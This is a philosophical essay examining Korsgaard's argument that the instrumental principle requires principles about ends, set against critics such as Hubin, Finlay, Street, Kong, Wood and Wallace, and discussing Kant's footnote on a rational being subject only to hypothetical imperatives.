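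The word "needs" also raises a difficulty. Korsgaard's remarks about temptation concern what a person must think to hold out, while her conclusion concerns what must be true if reason is to require anything of him. The belief he needs to hold out could be false. A woman may spend ten years restoring a house because she believes her great-grandfather built it, when he actually built the one next door. Her belief helps her through the cold winters and the bills as well as a true one would.

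### What the argument supports

Korsgaard states her conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes her as saying that there cannot be hypothetical imperatives without categorical ones, "or anyway" without principles directing us to certain ends, or without something that gives our ends normative status. In her abstract for the 2008 reprint, she insists that there must be required ends. It helps to separate three claims: that agents must take their ends to be worth pursuing, that there must be true reasons for ends, and, most ambitiously, that there must be ends that morality requires.

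The argument best supports the claim that agents must take their ends to be worthwhile. If resolve alone cannot keep someone at a task, she must see something in it that gives her a reason not to give up. The woman restoring the house meets this condition, and so might a miser or a fanatic. The claim does not specify which ends are good, so an agent could satisfy it even if she were wrong about everything she values.

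The claim that there must be true reasons for ends depends on the version of the principle that passes reasons from ends to means. On that version, if the woman has no reason to restore the house, the restoration gives her no reason to order slates for its roof. But if she still wills the restoration, knows it needs slates, and refuses to order them, she is incoherent for the same reason as the man who won't exercise, whatever the history of the house. So the argument supports the need for true reasons if the instrumental principle is supposed to give people reasons to take means, but it doesn't show that people can be incoherent only if there are true reasons.

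Having a reason to pursue an end also doesn't make that end required. The beauty of piano music may give a person a good reason to learn the piano, but nobody would call him irrational for taking up gardening instead. If many ends were worth pursuing and none were required, people would still have reasons to take the means to those ends. Howard would have a reason to pursue a long life and therefore a reason to have his injections, which seems to be all Korsgaard needs to explain why he should have them.

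Even a required end need not be a moral one. Prudence might require each of us to look after our own good over a lifetime, and this would be enough to require Howard to keep his end. Korsgaard has another argument, in *The Sources of Normativity*, that is meant to establish moral requirements. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, she thinks that our projects have value because we, as rational animals, confer value on them. On her view, our obligations come from our identity as potential citizens of a kingdom of ends, Kant's name for a community of rational beings under laws they give themselves. This argument depends on much more than the instrumental principle, and Korsgaard grants that its first part shows at most that a person must value her own humanity. She needs a further argument to establish obligations to other people.

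In a note to the 1997 paper, Korsgaard suggests that the distinction between moral principles and the instrumental principle may break down, because both express the basic requirement to give oneself a law. On this reading, morality is not a separate foundation for the instrumental principle. Anyone who commits herself to an end is already giving herself a law, and morality comes from the same activity. But a law that I give myself about my own health is not obviously a law for everyone. The claim that some ends are morally required depends on showing how a law for oneself becomes a law for everyone.

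### The heroic existentialist

Korsgaard considers a "heroic existentialist", who seems to need no reasons for his ends. He commits himself to an end without thinking that anything is good about it except that he chose it. He might resolve to cross a desert on foot while believing that nothing would be lost if he stayed at home. When his water runs low and he wants to turn back, he reminds himself that he chose to cross.

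Korsgaard replies that the existentialist's end is an object of his will and not merely of his desire. He has endorsed it, and to that extent he sees it as something he has reason to pursue. According to Wallace, this commits him to the general principle that one has reason to pursue whatever one has chosen, although the principle does not determine what he should choose. Wallace denies that everyone who carries out a resolution must accept even this principle.

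If Korsgaard is right about him, the existentialist does take his end to be worth pursuing, but only in the thinnest sense. All his ends are optional, yet he wills them, and he would be incoherent if he willed to cross the desert but refused to carry water. If he is possible, a person can be subject to the instrumental principle without accepting any required ends, so his case does not support Korsgaard's stronger conclusions. As Wallace points out, she seems unsure whether he is possible. Harry Frankfurt and David Velleman have held that someone who stood back from all his ends would have nothing to base a choice on. But the existentialist need not stand back from everything. He may feel drawn to deserts, as other people do, and refuse to treat the attraction as a justification.

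Whether the existentialist's choice gives him a reason is a separate question. If it does, anyone can create a reason for anything by choosing it, and the madman who wills a nuclear war acquires a reason to press the button. If it doesn't, the existentialist is mistaken about his reasons much as the woman is mistaken about her house. He would then have no true reason for his end, though he could still fail to do what his commitment involves.

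Korsgaard is more convincing about how little the existentialist can say to himself when he is tempted to give up his end. If he had promised to meet a friend, only the friend could release him, but here he answers only to himself. If his end matters only because he chose it, he can choose to turn back when he is thirsty, and by his own principle the new choice is as good as the old one. "I chose this" is a better answer than "I wanted this yesterday" only if choices are harder to undo than desires.

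### Ends that change with the weather

The difficulty is more obvious in an agent who gives up an end whenever the means to it become unpleasant. He resolves to be healthy, finds that exercise makes him sweat, and no longer wills to be healthy. He takes up Spanish and quits when he gets to the irregular verbs. Unlike Howard, who keeps willing a long life while he refuses the needle, this man never refuses the means to an end he still has. In trying to formulate the instrumental principle, Finlay points out that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to take the means on Thursday to an end he had on Monday and no longer has, so the principle must apply at each time only to the ends that a person has then. The man with shifting ends never gets anything done, but he never violates this principle.

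Hubin begins his paper with the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed. The king forbids the prince to yawn, then commands him to yawn when he cannot stop. When asked to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to give the order at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys him, but he has no authority, because he fits his commands to what was going to happen anyway. Similarly, the man whose ends shift adjusts them to his comfort, so the instrumental principle never requires him to do anything that he wasn't already disposed to do.

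One can't simply forbid people to give up ends when they learn what the means are. In one of Finlay's examples, a husband intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, but finds that he could get one only by stealing it. He should give up that end. The instrumental principle doesn't distinguish him from the man who stops exercising because he sweats, since both give up an end because of the means. If we think the husband is reasonable and the other man is feeble, it must be because we think avoiding theft is a good reason to give up a present, but avoiding sweat is a poor reason to give up one's health. The instrumental principle provides no basis for that judgment, which is the best evidence for Korsgaard's view that we also need a principle about ends.

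But the principle we need might not require any particular end. It could be a rule against dropping an end unless one has learned something relevant since adopting it. The rule would allow the husband to drop his end, because he has learned that he would have to steal. It would forbid the man who sweats from dropping his, because he already knew what exercise was like. It would not require him to adopt health as an end in the first place, and it would apply equally to stamp collecting. The rule would need its own defence, but it would explain what is wrong with him without assuming that rational beings must have certain ends.

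We may also have been too quick to find fault with him. Hubin describes a spa with a jacuzzi, a sauna and a pool, where entering any room costs a dollar. Arnold pays to go from the jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, then back to the jacuzzi. He has a pleasant evening, though someone who knew only what he did might think that his preferences were circular and that he had spent his money to end up where he began. Likewise, a man who goes from Spanish to pottery to chess may simply like starting new things. If he no longer cares about speaking Spanish, it is hard to see what he has lost. If he does still care, and will be ashamed when his Spanish cousins visit next month, then a Humean can criticise him by appeal to his own values as well as Korsgaard can.

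Korsgaard claims that someone who always gives in is not really an agent, but this does not settle the case either, because this man could give in on principle. He could adopt a policy of abandoning any end as soon as the means to it become unpleasant, and explain himself by it every time. But this policy defeats itself. When he has toothache, the only way to be comfortable is to go to the dentist, which is unpleasant, so by his own policy he must give up the end of being comfortable and keep the toothache. This is a foolish way to look after one's comfort, and one can see that without thinking that comfort is an end everyone must have.

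### Reasons that start from brute facts

Hubin presents Korsgaard's problem for Humeans as a conflict among three claims they seem bound to accept. The claims are that practical reason endorses things only as means to someone's ends, that ends convey reasons only if there are reasons for them, and that nobody can judge an ultimate end, which a person values for itself, to be rational or irrational in its own right. Together they imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Korsgaard responds by letting reason assess ends, while Hubin denies that ends need reasons behind them to convey reasons.

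He defends this by comparison with law. A parking order is valid because a council made it under a statute, and the statute is valid because of some more basic law, but this chain must end somewhere. Hans Kelsen thought it ended in a basic norm whose validity we must presuppose. H. L. A. Hart replied that the rule at the end of the chain is neither valid nor invalid. Officials simply accept it as the test of what counts as law, and to call a statute valid is to say that it passes this test. Hart thought that saying we presuppose the rule's validity is as odd as saying we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is the right length.

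According to Hubin, what a person values for itself has a similar place in practical reason, as a brute fact about her psychology. For an action to be rationally advisable, as he puts it, is just for it to be suitably related to such facts. A person's actions and values can still be criticized on this account. His character Amelia keeps the peace with her overbearing mother because she hopes that harmony will lead to a healthier relationship. If only standing up to her mother would achieve that, keeping the peace is inadvisable by the standard of what she herself wants. She might even have reason to stop valuing a healthy relationship, if it is hopeless and she neglects everything else for its sake.

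Korsgaard's objection to speaking of Howard's real end applies here too. She thinks a Humean who says that people ought to pursue what they really want has already gone beyond the instrumental principle. Hubin answers that his kind of Humean believes this, and that one cannot go beyond a theory by repeating it. He is right that there is no inconsistency here. But he also divides the Humean view into the thesis that reasons pass from ends to means and the thesis that they originate in what the agent desires or values. Only the first is instrumental, so Korsgaard is right that Humeans need more than the instrumental principle, though they do not need a required end.

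Hubin acknowledges that his view involves a "lowering of expectations". On his view, calling an action rationally advisable means only that it best promotes the agent's ends. He would urge people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi party to act against the reasons they have in this sense. Someone can know that he has a legal reason to do something and rightly think it unimportant. Similarly, someone can know what is advisable given a set of values without knowing what to do.

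Hubin thereby accepts a good part of what Korsgaard says. She argues that the instrumental principle can't tell people what they really ought to do unless something gives their ends authority, and Hubin does not claim that it can. His modest notion may be enough for an observer trying to understand Amelia. It is less satisfying for Howard in the clinic, who is wondering whether to have the injection, not which course is advisable from one perspective among others. Hubin would remind him that this perspective consists of Howard's own values. That helps if Howard already regards his wish for a long life as settling the matter, but then he takes his end to be worth pursuing, as Korsgaard says an agent must.

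*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* claims more for means-end reasoning, arguing as an interpretation of Kant that there would be genuine instrumental norms even if there were no others. Suppose I am determined to lose twenty pounds, and I conclude that I can do it only by giving up chocolate. I cannot consistently stay determined while refusing the only means, so from my point of view it is necessary that I will to give up chocolate. Because I also long for chocolate, I experience this necessity as an "ought". The essay marks this technical "ought" with a subscript to distinguish it from those of prudence and morality, either of which may outweigh it.

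The essay replies to Korsgaard by pointing out an ambiguity in the version of the principle that starts from a reason. A person's subjective reason for an end consists in her thinking it better to pursue the end than not to. She may think this from any motive, even while knowing she ought to do something else. If such a reason is enough for the principle to apply, no ends need to be required.

This does show that an agent can reach an "ought" without first establishing that her end is good. Yet a subjective reason may be nothing more than the fact that she wants one thing more than another. If so, this is the version of the principle that Korsgaard rejected because it derives a reason from a fact. The essay accepts that derivation and holds that an agent gets from "is" to "ought" by her own will. That "ought" lasts only as long as her resolution does, so if I abandon the diet when I see a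 cake, it no longer applies to me.

The essay appeals to a larger end to explain why I shouldn't so easily abandon the end of losing weight. Losing weight may serve my long-term health, and health serves my happiness, which Kant thinks is an end we all have by nature. This is a sensible answer to someone whose ends keep shifting, and it doesn't invoke morality. But it relies on an end that nobody chose and nobody can drop at will, so a natural end takes the place of Korsgaard's required one. If a person cared nothing for her future happiness, the essay's instrumental norms wouldn't constrain how she took up and dropped her ends.

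### Running the argument backwards

Korsgaard argues that if we are required to take the means to our ends, there must also be requirements on the ends themselves. She thinks we are required to take the means, so she concludes that there are requirements on ends. Finlay points out that one can accept the conditional but deny both that there are requirements on ends and that we are required to take the means. He doubts that reason requires anything of us independently of our desires, so he concludes that it does not require us to take the means to our ends either. On this view, Humeans who claim that instrumental rationality is the only rational requirement concede too much, and should follow Hume in denying that it is a requirement.

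This argument is valid, so the choice between Finlay and Korsgaard depends on whether we are more sure that Howard is irrational or that reason makes no demands on our ends. Most people are more sure that Howard is irrational. Finlay has to explain away that conviction, but his claim that nobody really intends an end while refusing the means is too doubtful to explain it away.

Someone who wants to keep the requirement on means does not have to accept required ends, however, because it is doubtful that the first implies the second. The argument best supports the claim that a committed agent must see some point in her end. A Humean can accept that without believing that reason commands any end, as long as the agent sees a point in her end because of her other concerns.

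### Humean constructivism

Sharon Street has developed a view of this kind. Constructivists hold that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own standpoint as beings who value things, rather than on facts independent of what anyone values. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard think that some values follow from the standpoint of any agent at all. Street, who calls her own position Humean constructivism, thinks that no substantive values do, so where an agent ends up depends on the values she starts with. She can still make an instrumental mistake, since her own values commit her to the means, and an end can gain support from the other things she cares about. If Howard loves his children and hopes to see them grow up, he can give himself a better reason to live than that he wanted to yesterday, though someone with other values might have no reason to give.

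Street presents a dilemma for Kantian constructivism about claims such as "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity". If such a claim states a truth about what an agent has reason to do, she thinks it assumes the sort of standpoint-independent fact that constructivists set out to avoid. If it instead states what it takes to be an agent, it is like saying that to be a parent one must have children, which is true but gives nobody a reason to have any. In Street's view, someone who takes nothing to be a reason is merely not an agent and violates no requirement. Her objection differs from Enoch's question of why one should be an agent, because she accepts that reasons can arise from the standpoint of agents but denies that this standpoint, as such, comes with any particular values.

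Kantian constructivists have answered Street with a dilemma of their own. Street accepts that agents have reason to take the means to their ends, but some things are means to every end. A person has to be alive to play chess, study philosophy or start a family, and she probably needs some freedom as well. So if instrumental reasons are genuine, every agent has a reason to secure these things, whatever she happens to value, and a reason that holds whatever one values looks categorical. They conclude that Street must become a Kantian if she accepts this. If she rejects it, she must give up the instrumental principle, and with it her own account of how values generate reasons, which would make her a sceptic about reasons altogether.

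Street can accept the point about universal means without becoming a Kantian. An agent's reason to stay alive still comes from the agent's ends and lasts only as long as those ends require it, so someone whose end is suicide has a reason to stay alive only until he has carried it out. Defenders of the dilemma admit that this result is trivial, and hope to improve on it by identifying further necessary means and by arguing separately for duties to other people. But the dilemma still yields only means that every agent needs, not ends that reason requires anyone to have. It also works only if the instrumental principle can generate reasons without a prior principle about which ends are good, and Korsgaard denies that it can.

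## Whether a rational being could be subject to hypothetical imperatives alone

In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793, 6:26), Kant imagines the most rational being in the world, which still needs the objects of its inclinations to move it to choose. The being works out what would satisfy its inclinations most overall, and how to get it, without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. Kant adds that if this law were not "given to us from within", no amount of subtle reasoning would lead us to it. He thus seems to allow for an agent that is subject only to the instrumental principle, which Korsgaard denies is possible.

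Suppose a being subject only to hypothetical imperatives owns a vineyard. It drinks less than it would like because it dislikes headaches, pays its pickers on time because they would otherwise leave, and tells customers the truth because lying would lose their business. Its conduct may look just like an honest person's until it has the chance to cheat a buyer who is leaving the country for good. A swindler who took that chance would know he was doing wrong and put profit ahead of morality. The vineyard owner could not be ranking profit above morality in this way, because no moral requirement applies to it.

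Kant attaches the footnote to a discussion of three predispositions in human nature: animality, humanity and personality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant: Radical Evil* describes a predisposition as generally a source of motivation for our choices and not itself a conscious choice. Humanity includes the reasoning that serves our other incentives, while personality is the capacity to treat respect for the moral law as a sufficient incentive. Kant opens the footnote by explaining why he lists personality separately. In Kahn's translation (*Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'*, 2013), he says that a being's having reason does not entail that its reason can determine its choices merely by representing its maxims as fit to be universal laws, "at least, not so far as we can see".

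The owner of the vineyard has humanity without personality. Since Kant connects responsibility with personality, we could not hold the owner responsible for cheating the buyer. The owner would not be evil either, because Kant thinks an evil person ranks self-love above the moral principle, and the owner has only self-love.

Ignorance of the moral law may not exempt the owner from it. A child who has never heard of logic still makes a mistake when she contradicts herself, so perhaps the owner violates the moral law without suspecting it. But Kant's footnote also concerns what the being's reason can do. He assumes that if an imperative binds someone who is aware of it, it can also move them. If the moral law could never move the owner, Kant would have no ground for saying that it binds the owner.

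### Two principles from one source

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard treats the footnote as a sign that Kant never corrected his mistake of tracing the force of hypothetical imperatives to desire. Because of this mistake, he thought he had to explain only how the moral law could move us by itself.

Korsgaard traces part of the mistake to an uneven comparison. Kant sets "you ought to exercise" beside "you ought to make only promises that you intend to keep" and finds that only the first is conditional, because it depends on someone's willing to be healthy. But in full, "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise" applies to every rational being with a body like ours, including people who care nothing for their health. Behind this imperative is the formal principle that we must take the means to our ends, just as behind the imperative about promises is the principle that we must act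 only on maxims we can will as universal laws. Neither formal principle specifies an action, so Korsgaard doubts that either is strictly an imperative. She thinks of them as principles of a practical logic that people use to work out what to do from their situations and desires. Both are unconditional, so on her view even the owner of the vineyard is subject to something that is not hypothetical.

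She argues that both formal principles follow from the fact that an agent is a cause. The instrumental principle follows in one step, because means are the causes available to someone who has set out to cause an end. The moral principle takes more steps. A cause works according to some law, so a will must have a law by which it decides what to do. A rational will cannot think of anything outside it as fixing that law, since the outside thing would then be responsible for what the will did. So the law must be the will's own.

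Kant argues that a law for every rational being can rest only on its universal form. His argument assumes that such a law cannot depend on another law. If the rule against insincere promises rested on a more basic rule to obey God, for instance, it would bind only those who had to obey God.

Korsgaard concludes that action requires both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative. Taking the means makes an action effective, and following a law one has chosen makes its effects one's own. A vineyard owner who wills a good harvest but never prunes does little to bring one about. If the owner prunes only because the desire for a good harvest happened to be strongest this morning, the vines get pruned, but it is hard to see what the owner contributed beyond being the place where the desire took effect.

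Korsgaard also has an objection to the footnote that doesn't rely on this derivation. Kant understands inclinations as personal tastes, like a taste for sweet things, which are not in themselves reasons to do anything. On his theory, a person's reason to satisfy one is that doing so will make him happy. So when the owner of the vineyard refuses a third glass for the sake of tomorrow, it is following a principle for choosing which inclinations to satisfy, and the instrumental principle does not supply one. If there is an imperative to seek happiness, Korsgaard says, it is not hypothetical. She seems to be right that a being that aims at the greatest sum has more than the instrumental principle, though the addition may be only prudence.

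### The step from autonomy to morality

Korsgaard acknowledges that this is not yet an argument for morality. She writes that Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to regard as laws are those we would regard as laws for anyone in our circumstances. Without this connection between autonomy and morality, the argument shows only that an agent needs some law of its own.

The owner of the vineyard seems to have a law, which is to do whatever will satisfy the owner most over its whole life. The owner can follow this law against the desire of the moment, and the law explains why the pruning is the owner's doing and not merely the effect of a passing wish. The argument about universal form shows what a law would have to be like to bind every rational being, but it doesn't show that a being must have a law of that kind to act. The owner could regard its law as binding only itself.

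Kant held in his later work that people choose the laws on which they act, and Korsgaard infers from this that all rational agents, including bad ones, are autonomous in a formal sense. She adds that nobody can autonomously will a principle that puts self-love above morality, so outside influences must partly cause any choice to act on one. This may be true of the swindler, who has both principles and ranks them, but it is harder to apply to a being that never had a second principle to rank. To show that such a being's prudence is less its own than morality would be, we would need the proof that she says is missing.

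She distinguishes two senses of "universal law", a principle that everyone could follow and one that everyone must follow. The proof would have to establish a law in the second sense, because duties arise only where it would be impermissible not to act on a principle. The vineyard owner might be content for everyone, including its customers, to pursue their own satisfaction, but that would make its principle universal in the first sense at most.

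Even if the owner is built to follow its inclinations, the question of what law it chooses still arises. Korsgaard asks you to imagine knowing that a device in your brain will determine everything you think today. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise that the device produced this decision. You rebel by going shopping, then realise that it produced the rebellion too. Trying to outguess the device can't help you decide anything. To do anything at all, you must ignore it and decide as though you were free. Likewise, the owner can't find out whether to prune by predicting what its inclinations will make it do.

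She grants that this doesn't prove the owner is free. In Kant's view, inner experience shows us only one thought following another, and something other than our own reasoning might cause the sequence. But this doubt applies as much to deciding to take the means to an end as to deciding to keep a promise, though Kant's footnote makes it look as if only the moral law were in question. If the owner's thoughts merely follow one another in a sensible order, it isn't acting on hypothetical imperatives either.

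### Whether the general principle is hypothetical

In *The Hypothetical Imperative* (1973), Thomas Hill agrees with Korsgaard that any fully rational person would follow the formal principle, and that we can establish this without premises about what human beings happen to desire. He still calls the principle hypothetical because it prescribes nothing specific until we know a person's ends. Korsgaard rejects this criterion without arguing at length.

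Hill's test picks out a real difference, since what some principles prescribe varies with what a person is trying to achieve. "Keep your promises" is not one of them. It also prescribes nothing definite until we know what someone has promised, but a promise is not an end, and it can bind a person who has lost all interest in what he promised. On Hill's classification, we can describe the vineyard owner just as Kant does, as a being subject to hypothetical imperatives alone, and count the general principle among them. On Korsgaard's, that description is wrong. Their disagreement about the owner is over a label, since both think that the general principle binds every rational being and is distinct from the moral principle.

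At the end of his paper, in a passage that the blogger KBJ (2009) reproduces, Hill remarks that both principles require a person to follow through on what he himself wills, because a rational and autonomous person adopts the constraints of morality himself. He sums up practical reason as "Do what you will." This is close to Korsgaard's idea that both principles come from the will's own activity, but it doesn't help us get from one to the other. The owner of the vineyard wills a good harvest and must follow through on that, but it has never adopted the constraints of morality, so the requirement to follow through doesn't commit it to them.

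Hill reads the general principle as a demand for consistency, which requires agents to take the necessary means or give up the end. Stephen Darwall and Jean Hampton read it similarly, and this is the most common reading of Kant. The demand binds every agent, since anyone can be inconsistent. Schroeder objects that this reading contradicts Kant's view that only moral imperatives are categorical. If people who want to play the cello well ought to practise only because everyone ought to be consistent, then the "ought" of consistency applies to everyone. Nobody's ends can explain that "ought", because it is supposed to explain how ends give rise to an "ought" at all. By Kant's definition, it would be categorical. We could also establish a categorical imperative merely by analysing a concept, which Kant thought impossible.

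This is a serious objection to the consistency reading as an account of Kant, but it does not undermine the example of the vineyard owner. On that reading, the owner is subject to one unconditional requirement, which it can satisfy either by pruning its vines or by ceasing to care about the harvest. The requirement implies nothing about how it should treat the buyer. The owner would therefore be subject to a categorical imperative as Kant defined it, but not to a moral one. The objection shows only that an unconditional requirement need not be moral, and that Kant's footnote would need rewording.

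A being subject only to hypothetical imperatives could give up any of its ends except one it has by natural necessity. Kant supposes that we have happiness as an end in this way. If this being did too, it could be consistent only by taking the means to happiness, and prudence would bind it almost as strictly as morality binds us.

Jamsheed Siyar (2013) rejects the consistency reading. He thinks that Kant's hypothetical imperatives apply only to people who will the end, and that they require taking the means, not choosing between taking the means and dropping the end. To avoid implying that a murderer ought to load his gun, he holds that the requirement applies only if the person permissibly wills the end. People can will immoral ends, but they are not then required to take the means. Korsgaard similarly makes the command to take the means conditional on the permissibility of both the end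 and the means.

If hypothetical imperatives apply only to permissible ends, the madman who intends a nuclear war is not required to press the button, which is a good answer to that case. But the view has a strange consequence for the vineyard owner, which is subject to hypothetical imperatives alone. Whether the owner ought to take the means to an end now depends on a moral standard it knows nothing about. It ought to prune, because growing grapes is permissible, but it is not required to forge the labels it intends to use to cheat the buyer. If the moral law does not apply to the owner, it is also unclear what would make any of its ends permissible. Perhaps everything is permissible for a being that is subject to no prohibitions, in which case the owner ought to forge the labels after all. Or perhaps nothing is permissible or impermissible for it, in which case no hypothetical imperative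 applies to it.

Schroeder also rejects the consistency reading and reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. On the version he defends, only ends that reason sets give rise to hypothetical imperatives. Inclination sets the owner's ends, so the owner may be subject to no hypothetical imperatives. This is so even though a being governed by separate imperatives, with no general principle behind them, at first seems to be exactly the being in the footnote.

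The consistency reading has the advantage of explaining what is wrong with an owner who is determined to cheat the buyer, knows that this takes forged labels, and can't be bothered to forge them. This owner has the same fault as one who won't prune, whatever we think of their ends. Siyar's reading explains why we can't offer the lazy cheat any reason to forge. We can accept both points if we allow that a being can be inconsistent without having a reason to take the means, and in that case the being in the footnote is possible.

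### Instrumental reason without a moral source

Camillia Kong defends the footnote as it stands. In *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012), she argues that Korsgaard merges instrumental reason with moral reason, and she cites 6:26 as directly contradicting Korsgaard's view. Kong was responding to the 1997 paper and related work, in which Korsgaard traces both kinds of reason to the agent's autonomy.

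Kong argues instead that instrumental reason gets much of its authority from theoretical reason, our capacity to know how things are. Even forming a desire takes some of this capacity, since someone who wants to make a certain kind of wine must have a concept of it and some experience of what she enjoys. Working out the means takes more, such as knowledge of plants and weather to judge whether late pruning will protect the buds from frost. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that theoretical reason judges whether our will can bring about its objects. On Kong's account, the owner of the vineyard needs inclinations, knowledge of nature and the ability to combine them, none of which involves the moral law.

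Kong adds that such reasoning belongs to beings with needs. God, as Kant describes him in his lectures on theology, needs nothing, so he would have no use for it. Kant's most rational being is thus the most rational "of this world", a creature that lacks things and has to find out how to get them. Kant didn't think much of such a life, writing in the second *Critique* that reason would not raise us in worth above the animals if it served only the purposes that instinct serves in them.

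Kong also thinks that if every choice of means already involves morality, we can't make sense of the conflict people feel between what they want and what they ought to do. She uses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who resolves to kill someone and regards himself as committed to going through with it. On Korsgaard's view, as Kong understands it, the Mafioso must will his maxim as a universal law, and so must give it up. Kong prefers to say that he reasons correctly about means, and that his reasoning is wrong by a separate moral standard.

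Kong is right about what Kant believed, but Korsgaard agrees in her later paper and argues that Kant was wrong. That paper also weakens the charge that she merges the two principles. It assigns effectiveness to one and ownership to the other, and two principles can share a source and remain distinct, just as two clauses of one statute can conflict. Kong needs to show that her own source is enough for a requirement to take the means. She writes that someone who fails to respond appropriately to his situation is insufficiently aware of his surroundings or lacks the relevant experience. But Howard knows all about the injections and still leaves the clinic, and more theoretical reasoning would not help him. If hypothetical imperatives bound the owner of the vineyard only through what it knew, it could make mistakes about frost but could never be irrational in Howard's way.

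### Whether the being sets its own ends

Allen Wood thinks Kant should not have written the footnote. Kahn reconstructs Wood's argument. Kant usually uses "humanity" to mean the power to set ends and organise them into a whole. To do this, a being must compare the value of different ends, so it must be aware of some standard of value, and for Kant morality is the foundation of all such standards. Any being with humanity would then be able to respond to the moral law. The same conclusion would also follow from the *Groundwork*, where Kant argues that a will not determined by outside causes is subject to the moral law.

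Kahn thinks this misreads the word. In the *Religion*, Kant says that humanity has practical reason at its root, but a practical reason that only serves other incentives. Kahn takes this to mean that the being in the footnote chooses means to ends that its desires have already fixed. It sets no ends, is not free, and has no will in Kant's sense. On this reading, Kant claims only that such beings are logically possible. It is even logically possible that we are among them, and that what we call setting an end is only the working of a mechanism, like a turnspit. Kant thinks we can't rationally believe this about ourselves, but that reflecting on the concept of reason can't rule it out.

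This reading makes Kant consistent, but it has a drawback. Hypothetical imperatives apply to someone who wills an end, so if the being wills no ends, it is not subject to any hypothetical imperatives, and therefore not subject to them alone. We could predict that it will prune its vines when it wants grapes, and if it fails to, we could say that something has gone wrong with it, as we might say of a clock. But it would not be violating a commitment, because it would have made none.

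The footnote suggests a being that does more than this, since Kant describes it as having a power of choice and reflecting on the greatest sum of its satisfactions. Kong points out that on Kant's view animals can't bring their appetites together in thought like this, and that doing so gives human beings some distance from any particular inclination. The owner who passes up the third glass has that distance. It chooses among the things it is inclined to want, even if it never asks whether a want is worth having.

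If the owner does will its ends, Wood's argument applies to it, since comparing ends requires a standard. But the owner already has a standard, which is how much satisfaction each end will bring over its life. Wood also claims that this standard must rest on morality, but he takes that claim from Kant's moral theory instead of deriving it from the act of comparing. Korsgaard leaves the same step unproved in another form. Unless someone can prove it, a being could commit itself to ends, be irrational if it refuses the means, and be subject to no moral law, provided that it can rank its ends.

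## Commitment to an end one does not think good

A person can pursue an end that she ranks low. For example, a woman decides late at night to buy a bottle of rum, although she thinks it would be better to go to bed. The first shop is closed and the second has run out, but she keeps looking until she finds one that will sell her a bottle. Wallace uses cases like this to argue against Korsgaard's idea of commitment.

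Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that the woman has committed herself to getting the rum and doesn't merely want it. But Korsgaard thinks that someone who chooses an end endorses it, which means accepting a general principle about what gives her a reason to pursue it. Wallace thinks the woman can commit herself without endorsing anything. They disagree about what she must think when she chooses, not about whether her choice really gives her a reason.

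### Choosing against one's own judgment

Judging that an act is best is different from choosing to do it, though the choice usually follows the judgment so closely that the two are easy to confuse. A tourist who has walked for hours thinks her aching feet are a good reason to stop at a café, and she decides to stop. "Decide" can mean either reaching that judgment or forming the intention to stop. In weakness of will (akrasia), someone intentionally acts against her own judgment of what would be best.

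Wallace asks which principle the woman could be accepting, if her choice consists in accepting one. It can't be that she ought to buy the rum, because she thinks she ought not to. It might be that there is something to be said for buying it, which she probably accepts, but she also accepts that there is more to be said for going to bed. If choosing were only accepting such judgments, one would expect her to choose what she judges best. She doesn't, so her choice must involve something besides her judgments.

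Sometimes an agent sees nothing good in his end. A man in a spiteful mood may resolve to burn all his roommate's books without believing that this is at all justified. Wallace allows that something must make the burning look attractive to the man, and his anger does, perhaps because burning the books would be bad. But a thought can occur to someone without his accepting it, as when a lecturer thinks, on the first warm day of term, how good it would be to go to the beach, but doesn't accept that the pleasure is a reason to skip his class.

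Wallace has better examples than the bonfire, because a man angry enough to burn books may well believe, while the anger lasts, that his roommate deserves it. It is harder to explain away the case of people who turn on the television knowing that there is nothing on and that they ought to get back to work, since they don't seem to change their minds as they reach for the remote.

Korsgaard argues that a choice is an agent's own only if she could fail to carry it out, and that this requires a general principle to measure her conduct against. Wallace accepts that failure must be possible, but thinks that a plan is enough for that. A man who resolves to burn all the books fails if he forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen. We don't have to suppose that he approves of his resolution to tell that it is his and that he hasn't carried it out.

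Korsgaard also compares willing to believing, which Wallace thinks is a mistake. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is paradoxical to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it". It is not paradoxical to say "I ought to work, but I'm going to watch television". Parents whose daughter was on a ship that sank may go on believing that she is alive while granting that all the evidence is against it, but they can't believe this while also judging that she is dead. A person can, however, choose to watch television while judging outright that working would be better.

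Wallace concedes that choices of this kind are a poor basis for planning. If a man thinks he ought to spend next Saturday in the office reading admissions files, it would be odd for him to say that he intends to stay at home and watch the game, because he would be hoping not to carry out that intention. Whether someone persists with such a choice also depends on what interrupts them. The woman drives on when she finds a shop closed, but the man burning the books will almost certainly stop if he becomes interested in a football match on television, because by then his anger will have faded. This is a large concession to Korsgaard, whose examples of temptation often concern ends that take months or years to achieve.

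### Cleverness

Wallace uses the word "cleverness", which he borrows from translations of Aristotle, for skill in pursuing ends that one thinks bad. Many people show it in the ways they find to put off difficult work. The woman looking for rum shows it too, and she seems to be using the same ability that others use to pursue good ends. But if she is determined to have rum, knows she must drive to get it, and can't be bothered to look for her car keys, she is as incoherent as the man on the sofa, even though she would be better off staying at home.

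If this is right, the instrumental principle applies to ends that people don't endorse, so its force can't come from the value they see in those ends. Stephen Darwall suggested to Wallace that weak-willed people might choose on the hypothesis that their end is valuable, and that the principle might bind them on that hypothesis. Wallace answers that they reject the hypothesis. He also denies that the principle gives the woman a reason to drive. Following Broome, he thinks it only rules out a combination of attitudes, so she could satisfy it equally well by going to bed.

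Wallace still has to explain why the combination is irrational. The woman's commitment to getting the rum distinguishes her from someone who merely wants it, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with her if she leaves the keys where they are.

### A contradiction among beliefs

Wallace's explanation starts from another difference between wanting and intending. Someone can want global warming to stop immediately while knowing this is impossible, but he can't intend to stop it immediately. Wallace infers that a person who intends to do something must at least believe that he can do it.

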